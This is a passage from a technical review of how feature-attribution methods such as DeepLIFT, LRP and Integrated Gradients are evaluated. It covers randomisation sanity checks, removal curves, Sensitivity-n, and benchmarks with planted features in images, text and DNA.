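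DeepLIFT passed the test because it keeps the signs of the weights. Under the Rescale rule, a ReLU's multiplier always lies between 0 and 1, so each entry in a layer's matrix takes its sign from its weight, as it does for the gradient. Changing one sign in the small example gives the matrix with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. Its columns are perpendicular, and so are those of its fourth power, which has rows $(-7, 24)$ and $(-24, -7)$, so the signals from the two top units stay as distinct as they were at the start.

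Negative entries don't always prevent convergence, however. The matrix with rows $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$ approaches rank one just as fast as the original. LRP settings that give some weight to negative contributions also converged in most of the tests. The theory therefore explains how DeepLIFT can avoid convergence, but only the measurements show that it did so on these three networks.

A test with an altered version of DeepLIFT confirmed the explanation. The original tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but each can still affect the other because a negative weight reverses a signal's sign. Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction by passing positive contributions only through positive weights and negative ones only through negative weights. The altered version still used a baseline but was among the fastest methods to converge, so the mixing of signs protects DeepLIFT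 from this convergence, not the comparison with a baseline.

Attempts to repair the failing methods have mostly changed the maps without fixing the underlying problem. One common approach applies LRP's basic rule in the dense layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this made the maps change with the weights, but mainly because whole regions became brighter or darker, while the detail within them stayed the same.

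### Noise and the measure of similarity

A method can do well in the weight test merely because its maps are noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, trace this to a factor in the formula for SSIM:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result on this test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which improves the results of every method built on them.

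In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods but barely changed for Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule. On VGG-16, the largest gap between methods narrowed only from 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounts for at most a small part of the gap.

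They also proposed a test that doesn't compare maps directly. It measures how much more disordered the scores become, by the entropy of their histogram, when the whole network is randomized. This test ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the original ranking. But it isn't conclusive either, because in a few settings it ranked randomly drawn scores above some real methods.

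Other choices of measure matter as much. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a paper on a new variant of LRP, randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after. Their similarity was about 1.00 by rank correlation and about 0.99 by the directions of their edges, but only 0.45 to 0.56 by SSIM. The maps would fail the test on the first two measures, which show almost no change, but could pass on SSIM.

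### What should stay the same

The weight test assumes that random weights change what the network does, but they may change it less than expected, and a faithful map should then change little too. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. The logits before and after were still strongly correlated. When they used LRP to split the explanation into two parts, the part that ran through the skip connection stayed practically the same.

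Networks without skip connections also keep some of their structure. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the lake should get low scores whether the upper layers are trained or random. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. For example, two equally large groups of units, one ten times as active as the other, might connect to the same unit above through random weights. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the more active group raises that unit's input, the less active group raises it by more only about 3% of the time.

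They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects the map, but not which of two methods that pass is better. Several of them had helped invent LRP, which had done badly on the test, but their argument doesn't depend on that. It also leaves much of the case against the $z^+$ rule intact, because the rank-one theorem doesn't use a measure of similarity and the random-logit test doesn't change the network.

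### The choice of task

When an image contains only a digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so their maps can rightly look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one task, each image showed two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended on only one of them. They trained a network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

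Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network. It highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, where the plain gradient did the same. Guided Backpropagation therefore passes the test on this task, and its map is also correct. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original experiments give no reason to prefer the gradient over Guided Backpropagation.

Their evidence is example maps rather than measurements, and their networks could differ in every layer. A method that depends on the early layers but little on the last ones can pass such a comparison, because the early layers also learn to ignore the baboon. The result is therefore compatible with Sixt and colleagues' finding that randomising the last layer alone leaves the map unchanged. Hedström and colleagues likewise found that randomising the whole network changed the maps of every method they tested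 to some degree.

### Newer networks

Researchers have since run the test on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a test of a small one that produces its own map as part of its prediction. When all the weights were randomized, the Integrated Gradients map changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the old and new maps. For the built-in map, the top-scoring tenth of patches before and after randomization overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Its cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map had failed the test.

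Cosine similarity is misleading here because the built-in map is smooth and has no negative values. If two patches score 10 and 9 before randomisation and 9 and 10 after it, their ranking has reversed, but the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is still 0.994.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats an LRP map as the sum of many weighted paths through the backward pass, from output to input, and measures how far the distribution of those paths shifts when the network's weights are randomized. This measure separated trained from random networks even where their maps looked alike. It may help researchers who study the backward pass, but someone who sees only the maps still can't tell those networks apart.

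In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested eleven networks, including two vision transformers. Explanations from networks pretrained on a large general dataset depended more on the learned weights, but their scores did not consistently fall more within the regions that people had marked as relevant. Although human markings are an imperfect standard, the result suggests that explanations can depend more on the weights without being more accurate. DeepLIFT was not among the five methods they used, so its good record still comes mainly from older convolutional networks.

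### Necessary at most

A program that ignores the network and draws new random scores each time would pass the weight test with nearly the best possible SSIM, so passing can't show that a map is faithful. Real methods can also pass even if their backward rule isn't fixed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all the logits and sets some features' scores to zero. These two steps were enough for both gradient times input and LRP to pass the tests.

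Failing the test is more informative than passing it, but only if the randomisation changed the model's behaviour and the similarity measure suits the maps. If so, a map that stays the same can't explain what the trained weights contribute. DeepLIFT avoids this failure, but its scores can still be misleading, as they are when the Rescale rule is applied to a network that computes the minimum of two numbers.

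## Do the highlighted features matter when they are removed?

An attribution map that changes with the network's weights may still highlight the wrong features. Removal tests check for this by removing the features with the highest scores, running the network again and measuring how far the output falls. These tests can evaluate the scores of any method, including occlusion, which itself computes scores by removing features.

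### Insertion and deletion curves

A deletion curve plots the probability of the original class as pixels are removed from the intact image in order of their scores, highest first. If the network relies on the top-ranked pixels, the curve falls early. For an insertion curve, all the pixels are removed first and then restored in the same order, so a good ranking makes the curve rise early.

Let $T_i$ be the $i$ highest-ranked of $d$ features, $N$ the set of all features, and $P(S)$ the probability when only the features in $S$ are present. The area under each curve is its average height:

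$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} P(T_i), \qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} P(N \setminus T_i)$$

A good ranking has a high insertion area and a low deletion area, and researchers often report the insertion area minus the deletion area. They must also choose what replaces a removed pixel. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow the usual practice of setting deleted pixels to zero but starting the insertion curve from a blurred copy of the image.

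The ranking with the best area under the insertion curve may not have the best area under the deletion curve. In the invented film-review model, "superb", "brilliant" or both give a probability of 0.6, and "again" adds 0.3. If the words are ranked "superb", "again", "brilliant", the probability is 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 as they are inserted in that order, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0 as they are deleted.

| Ranking | Insertion area | Deletion area | Difference |
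|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "again", "brilliant" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "superb", "brilliant", "again" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| "again", "superb", "brilliant" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The first ranking is best by insertion and worst by deletion, and the difference is 0.3 for every possible ranking. The reason is that all three words have the same Shapley value, 0.3. If features interact only in pairs and both curves use the same replacement values, then

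$$P(S) - P(N \setminus S) = \phi(S) - \phi(N \setminus S)$$

where $\phi(S)$ is the sum of the Shapley values of the features in $S$. An interaction between a feature in $S$ and one outside it adds nothing on the left, and on the right its two halves cancel. Ranking the features by their Shapley values therefore gives the largest possible difference between the areas. Interactions among three or more features break the equation, and an image network is likely to have many of those.

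### Sensitivity-n

The curves depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring a set of positive scores would leave both areas the same, although the scores would no longer add up to the change in output. Ancona and colleagues proposed a test that also takes the sizes of the scores into account, after comparing two maps of a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients, unlike occlusion, gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. When they removed pixels one by one, following occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion better describes the effect of each pixel alone, while Integrated Gradients better describes the combined effect of many pixels.

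An attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-$n$ if the scores of any $n$ features add up to the change in output when those $n$ features are removed. For every set $A$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in A} R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[A = 0]})$$

Occlusion satisfies this for $n = 1$ by construction. When $n$ is the total number of features, the property is completeness with a baseline of zero, so Integrated Gradients satisfies it, and so does DeepLIFT in networks that don't multiply units together.

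Sensitivity-$n$ requires the scores of any $n$ features to add up to the change in output when those features are removed. No set of scores can satisfy this for every $n$ if features interact. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so $n = 1$ requires both scores to be 1, as in occlusion. Setting both to zero also lowers the output by 1, so $n = 2$ requires the scores to add up to 1. The number of equations grows much faster than the number of scores. Ten features have ten scores, but there are 1,023 groups of them to remove, each with its own equation. These equations can all hold only if removing a group always has the same effect as the sum of the separate removals.

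Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, LRP's epsilon rule, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ if and only if the model behaves linearly. Some of these methods need only that the inputs don't interact. For example, $x_1^2 + x_2$ is nonlinear, but at $(3, 1)$ occlusion's scores of 9 and 1 exactly predict the change in output from removing either input or both. Gradient times input gives 18 and 1, which overstates the effect of removing $x_1$.

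No method can pass for all $n$, so in 2017 Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For each input, they tested 100 random groups of features of each chosen size, up to about 80% of the features. Occlusion's total scores matched the changes in output best for groups of a few features, but the correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which mostly behaved alike, did better on large groups. In a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was near its maximum for almost every $n$, which means the network had become nearly linear.

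On Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a feature raised or lowered the output. The test favored the methods in one respect, because it set removed features to zero, their baseline. It also measured correlation, which doesn't change when all the scores are too large by the same factor.

A similar test has since given much worse results. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) replaced random groups of features with baseline values in four image networks, each tested on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of photographs of bird species. The average correlation for Integrated Gradients was between −0.017 and −0.004 in all eight cases, which is practically zero. The paper's own method, which scores groups of interacting pixels, reached 0.25 in one case and less than 0.13 in the others. Each random group contains pixels from all over the picture, so the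 groups' total scores may differ too little for the test to detect a relationship. The scattered gaps also damage the image, and the network may be responding to that damage.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to all removal tests, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017, is that the removal itself can change the model's output. A ranking that scatters its top pixels over the picture could do well merely because removing them creates a disruptive pattern. The replacement pixels can even add evidence. For example, black pixels in a photograph of a horse might look like a zebra's stripes.

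The results depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. Møller and colleagues measured the insertion area minus the deletion area on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. Integrated Gradients scored 0.191 when the replacement was zeros, 0.160 with blur and 0.138 with noise. RISE, a perturbation method that averages random masks, weighting each by the model's output on the masked image, scored 0.267, 0.198 and 0.266 respectively. RISE scored higher each time, but its lead was more than three times as large with noise as with blur.

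### Retraining, and training with gaps

One remedy is to train a network on the altered images so that they are familiar to it. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed doing this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher ranks the pixels in every image, removes the top-ranked ones from the training and test images, and trains a new network on what is left. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones can't replace. Many popular methods were no better than a random ranking on this test, and only certain ways of averaging over noisy copies of the image did better.

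ROAR takes a great deal of computation. Testing four attribution methods at five levels of removal requires 20 trained networks, before any repeats to average out chance, and each method must first score the whole training set. ROAR also measures the accuracy of the new networks rather than the one that the scores explain. If we delete "superb" from every film review, a retrained model can rely on "brilliant" instead and lose little accuracy, even if the original model relied on "superb" alone. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a method accurately outlines a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to label as a bird.

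Mehrotra and colleagues avoided retraining because of the computation it requires. They used ROAD, a test that replaces each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours. This makes the gaps less noticeable, so the altered image stays closer to the training data, but the network may still process it differently from an ordinary photograph.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) takes another approach, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS). It uses a network trained on images with missing patches, so that images with a deleted patch resemble its training data. The test divides an image into a 4-by-4 grid of patches, deletes one patch at a time and measures the drop in the network's output. It then compares the ranking of the 16 drops with the ranking of the patches' attribution scores using Spearman's rank correlation,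 which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

This takes one extra round of training per network, and the retrained network can then be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each method. But the results describe the specially trained network, which may not be the one in use. The patches are also too large to test fine detail, and deleting them one at a time does not test how they work together.

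A method can also get a perfect score on IDSDS by deleting each of the 16 patches in turn and reporting the signed changes in output as its explanation, which takes only 17 forward passes. IDSDS therefore measures how well a method predicts the results of patch occlusion. That is useful for judging a backward-pass method, but of little use for deciding which of two perturbation methods is better.

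### DeepLIFT and its rivals in 2026

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) used IDSDS to compare a new perturbation method with older ones on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Each network was tested on between 7,000 and 8,300 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly. A second test used about 500 computer-generated pictures per network from the FunnyBirds dataset and replaced one body part at a time, either by filling the gap from its surroundings or by covering the part with background texture. The table gives the average rank correlation over the three networks.

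| Method | ImageNet, IDSDS | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 16 copies | −0.015 | −0.045 |
| Gradient × input | 0.098 | 0.019 |
| Integrated Gradients, 32 steps | 0.242 | 0.271 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.341 | 0.197 |
| The new method, nine steps | 0.379 | 0.406 |

DeepLIFT was clearly better than Integrated Gradients on ImageNet and clearly worse on FunnyBirds. On ImageNet it was also about nine times as fast and needed 6.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 50.4. The published IDSDS results for ResNet-50 support the figures, since Integrated Gradients scored 0.194 here and 0.196 in the 2024 paper.

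Even DeepLIFT's correlation of 0.341 is modest. It is only slightly below the 0.371 you got by ranking the patches by the absolute size of their true deletion effects, which ignores whether each deletion raises or lowers the output. The direction matters much more for some networks than for others. The ranking by absolute size scored 0.671 on VGG-16 but only 0.058 on ViT-B/16, presumably because deleting a patch often raises the transformer's output.

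SmoothGrad's result is expected for a local attribution. Suppose the output is $-x$ and a pixel has the value −1. Setting the pixel to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the pixel contributes positively. But its derivative is −1, so ranking pixels by signed gradient puts it near the bottom. Multiplying the derivative by the pixel's value gives 1, which has the correct sign.

SmoothGrad did much better in a different test on ViT-B/16. *Playing the Network Backward* reports the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) over the first 20% of removals for 565 ImageNet photographs. The plain gradient scored 8.08, SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies scored 7.02, and a version of LRP designed for transformers was best at 6.43. This test ranked individual pixels instead of whole patches, so the two results don't contradict each other. The paper's main comparison didn't include DeepLIFT or Integrated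 Gradients, and each method's settings were chosen to match object outlines. The paper's own new method matched the outlines best, but its deletion score of 7.48 was worse than SmoothGrad's.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients using ROAD. Their score is the drop in the output for the predicted class as the top-ranked pixels are removed, averaged over 1,000 correctly classified images. A higher score is better.

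| Network | ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | ImageNet, DeepLIFT | CUB, Integrated Gradients | CUB, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

On ImageNet, DeepLIFT was far ahead on three networks and level on ResNet101. On VGG16 and DenseNet121 it even beat the paper's own method, which scored 0.34 and 0.38. On CUB it was behind on all four networks, although the gaps for VGG16 and DenseNet121 were smaller than the variation between runs. Integrated Gradients scored about 0.6 on CUB, so its ranking of pixels helped find the influential ones, even though the sums of its attributions had practically no correlation in the test with random groups.

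The two papers used different networks and different ways of removing features, yet in both DeepLIFT did better than Integrated Gradients on general photographs and worse on photographs of birds. The reason is unclear. On large image networks, DeepLIFT can do much better or much worse than Integrated Gradients, so it is no longer safe to treat it as a fast approximation of that method, even though the experiments of 2017 suggested it was one.

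DeepLIFT did worst on DINOv2, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters. In You's test on 238 photographs with labelled object parts, the rank correlation was 0.068 for DeepLIFT and 0.213 for Integrated Gradients with 32 steps. DeepLIFT took 0.08 seconds per image and Integrated Gradients took 1.4, but the extra speed is little use if the ranking is nearly random. The cause may be the products in DINOv2's attention layers, which DeepLIFT's standard rules don't cover.

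### What a high score proves

If the area under these curves measured faithfulness, the best explanation would be the ranking that maximises it. Møller and colleagues applied this idea in Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to rank the pixels while the explained network stays fixed. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the ranking to raise the probability of the original class. Small changes in the pixel scores usually leave the top $k$ unchanged and so provide no useful gradient, so the training uses a smooth approximation of the selection.

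The study compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area for four of the methods. DeepLIFT was not included.

| Network | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | RISE | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.568 | 0.607 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.158 | 0.332 | 0.253 | 0.468 |
| VGG16 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.532 | 0.395 |
| ViT | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.336 | 0.506 |

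Ra-NEM came first on three networks and fifth on VGG16. The gradient-based methods fell well short of the best ranking on every network except the transformer, where Integrated Gradients came close. The same gap appears in the share of pixels that had to be set to zero before the label changed. On ResNet-50, this averaged 17% of the image in Ra-NEM's order and 31% in the order from Integrated Gradients.

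These results prove that better rankings exist for this purpose, but a ranking can do well without describing how the network processed the original image. Suppose a digit classifier labels an all-white picture as an 8. If we keep only the white pixels that form an 8 and set the others to black, the classifier will recognise the 8 with confidence. The ranking that puts those pixels first therefore has an excellent insertion curve, even though the original picture contained no 8.

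Møller and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing three kinds of replacement, since a blurred white image is still white and blurring therefore can't be used to draw shapes on it. Their method also kept its lead when they changed the replacement used in the evaluation. On ConvNeXt, however, its lead over Integrated Gradients shrank from 0.275 with zeros to 0.101 with blur, so much of the advantage depended on the replacement used in the test.

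A single ranking also can't be right for every number of features unless the best set of $n$ features is always part of the best set of $n + 1$, a condition that Møller and colleagues consider unrealistic for many models. Consider the function $\max(0.6a,\, bc)$ with all three inputs at 1. The best single feature is $a$, which gives 0.6, but the best pair is $b$ and $c$, which gives the full output of 1. The ranking $a$, $b$, $c$ has an insertion area of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for $b$, $c$, $a$. The ranking with the highest area therefore starts with a feature that can be removed from the intact input without changing the output.

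That ranking is still informative, because $a$ can produce most of the output by itself. A high insertion area shows that the top-ranked features are enough to sustain the prediction when the rest are replaced in a particular way. It does not show that the prediction depended on those features or how much each one contributed. DeepLIFT's scores are in units of the output, while Ra-NEM's have no meaning beyond their order, but neither curve measures this difference.

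## Do the scores find features that are known to matter?

Removal tests examine networks whose reasoning is unknown, so a bad result may come from the scores or from the damage to the image. To avoid this ambiguity, researchers can plant a feature in the training data, train a network that has to depend on it, and check whether the scores highlight it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the kind of mistake these tests imitate. If a cancer centre prints a timestamp on its X-rays, a general hospital does not, and most of the cancer cases come from the centre, a network can learn to look for the timestamp instead of the tumour.

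### Making sure the network uses the feature

Zhou and colleagues randomly flip some labels before adding an artefact such as a timestamp to the cancer images, because a network trained on the original labels might classify the images by their tissue and ignore the stamp. They keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the artefact only to images whose new label is positive. At $r = 0.5$ the original content doesn't help predict the new label, so a network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of only 50%, and one that reaches 95% on a large test set must be using it.

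They then compute the share of the attribution that falls in the region $F$ where the artefact can appear:

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |R_i|}{\sum_{i} |R_i|}$$

The region has to include places where an artefact is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. High scores along the empty top edge of a negative image would then be correct.

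Earlier tests did not scramble the labels. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared pairs of models with supposedly known differences in what they relied on, and found that some methods were more likely to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained to recognise scenes could always use the background alone, even if a foreground object also revealed the scene.

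Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), which placed all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so the background was enough for it, but it may have used the animals too. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on this dataset, it could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone. A map that highlights part of the dog may therefore be right, even though the test counts it as an error.

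*AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that didn't learn what its designers intended. The images had informative objects in the centre and at the edge, but the network reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge. A faithful map would therefore have left out the central objects, which were half of the supposedly correct answer. One remedy is to design both the network and the data by hand, but a method that works on hand-built networks may not work on trained ones.

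The same problem arose with tabular data, in tasks where one feature reversed the effect of another. Some models trained on these tasks learned to suppress the effect instead of reversing it. The explanations were therefore judged by how each trained model behaved on new data, rather than by what the training data were meant to teach it.

Even scrambling the labels shows only where the useful information is, not which part of it the network uses. A network might recognise a watermark by a single letter, or by the brightness of the corner. If it uses the letter, a map that highlights only that letter gets a perfect score when the test measures the share of attribution inside the watermark, but a poor one when the test compares the map with the outline of the whole watermark.

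### Planted features in photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species, after assigning the labels at random and adding one of five artefacts to the images: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, noise or a watermark. Accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of the runs, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen in the artefact's region. The researchers tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. None of the five consistently put nearly all its attribution in that region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map.

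The methods detected a watermark's presence more easily than its absence. SHAP gave larger watermarks a higher share, although users need the most help with faint ones. For most other combinations of method and artefact, the share barely rose as training made the network more dependent on the artefact.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the original content is informative too, and Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to decide how much credit the artefact should get. They treat the artefact and the original content as two players and the network's accuracy as the payoff. Suppose accuracy is 50% with neither, $a$ with the content alone, and 100% whenever the artefact is present. The artefact adds 0.5 if it comes first and $1 - a$ if it comes second, an average of $(1.5 - a)/2$. Together the players add 0.5, so the artefact's share is $1.5 - a$. Since $a$ can be at most $r$, that share is at least 70%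 when $r = 0.8$. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as they should, but its scores for the other artefacts showed no such trend.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, tested relative importance in more detail with a dataset of computer-generated birds. The birds belong to 50 invented species, each defined by a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program can redraw any bird without one of its parts. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the redrawn images resemble ones the network was trained on. For each of 500 test images, Hesse and colleagues added up the attribution within each part and compared the ranking of the five parts with how much the logit dropped when each part was removed.

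They report this rank correlation on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship. Converted back to the usual scale, where 0 means no relationship, some of the results are:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

Integrated Gradients was much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. On average, the parts it highlighted covered about 90% of a set sufficient to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues also asked for explanations of two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. Integrated Gradients gave the right pair the higher score in 91% to 98% of comparisons. The study did not include DeepLIFT, but in You's later test on the same dataset, DeepLIFT ranked between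 gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

The correct ranking comes from occluding one part at a time, so this test, like IDSDS, favours perturbation methods such as RISE. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that processes each part separately.

Researchers still use the dataset. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) includes it in an evaluation of attribution methods. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extend the dataset's approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They found significant limitations in the nine widely used methods they tested.

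### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted made-up words in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In another, the word determined the label only if a second word was also present, and in a third, the order of two words determined it. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger.

To check that the networks had learned these rules, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts whose labels depended only on the planted words. The networks were at least 99.7% accurate, compared with 50% for networks trained on the original data. The researchers then measured precision, the fraction of the planted words that appeared at the top of the ranking. For a two-word rule, a precision of 0.5 can mean that a method always finds one word and misses the other. The table shows the results on short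 film reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
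| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT was one of the worst for two-word rules on the LSTM. It scores each word by the length of the gradient with respect to the vector that represents the word. This is a local attribution without a sign, but the test depends only on which words rank highest, so it doesn't penalise a method for getting the direction or size of a word's effect wrong. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel.

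Each result comes from a single trained network, so small differences mean little. The large differences are still a good reason not to choose a method by its reputation or by its results on another architecture. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it to explain the real model, by training a similar model that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds that feature.

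Real shortcuts usually predict the label less reliably than a made-up word that always matches it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) placed actors' names in about 0.3% of the training reviews for the language model GPT-2. Putting the "bad" actor's name into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor's name into negative reviews cut it from 70% to 33%. A name that matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

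Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the shortcut to a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. These heads responded to the actor's name and pushed the model towards a label. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from a review with the "bad" actor into a run with a neutral name, they reproduced 57% of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. This experiment tests a mechanism inside the network, while a ranking of words can only suggest where to look for one. They used what they learned about the heads to build a new attribution method, which traces the output of individual heads back to the words.

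### Real DNA

Researchers use DeepLIFT mainly in genomics. The original paper used simulated sequences with planted motifs. For real genomes, which have no planted motifs, researchers can instead compare the scores with known motifs or with the measured effects of mutations. To measure these effects, a laboratory makes many copies of a regulatory sequence, each with one letter changed, and tests how strongly each copy activates a gene.

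Both comparisons test the network and the explanation together. If a mutation halves the activity in the cell but the network predicts no change, a faithful score for that letter may be close to zero and will look like a failure of DeepLIFT. In-silico mutagenesis on the same network helps to separate the network's errors from DeepLIFT's. Comparing its results with the laboratory measurements shows how well the network has learned the biology, and comparing them with DeepLIFT's scores shows how well the scores predict the network's response to single mutations. In-silico mutagenesis is still an imperfect standard for the scores, because changing one letter may have no effect if a second copy of the motif can compensate.

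The same distinction applies when pathologists use heatmaps of tissue. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal validity" for whether a highlighted region affects the prediction and "causability" for whether the explanation makes sense to an expert. A high score on a known motif is evidence of causability, but only a change in the network's output when the motif is altered can establish causal validity.

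The scores can also depend on the arbitrary constant that Shrikumar and colleagues removed from the four weights at each DNA position. Suppose a network adds a weight for the letter at one position, and consider two versions:

| | A | C | G | T | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both versions give 3 for an A and 1 for any other letter, so they are the same function on every real sequence. But gradient times input gives an A a score of 3 in version 1 and 2 in version 2. The scores differ because the two versions would behave differently if the four numbers that code a letter did not add up to 1, which never happens in a real sequence.

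Subtracting the mean of the four derivatives at each position removes this difference. The means are 1.5 and 0.5, so A scores 1.5 in both versions, which is how much more an A contributes than an average letter. DeepLIFT gives the same result without a correction if each letter has a baseline value of 0.25 and the user adds up the four scores at the position. The total is $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5$ for version 1 and $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$ for version 2. Any other baseline whose four values add up to 1 also removes the arbitrary constant.

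### Confirming a shortcut and discovering one

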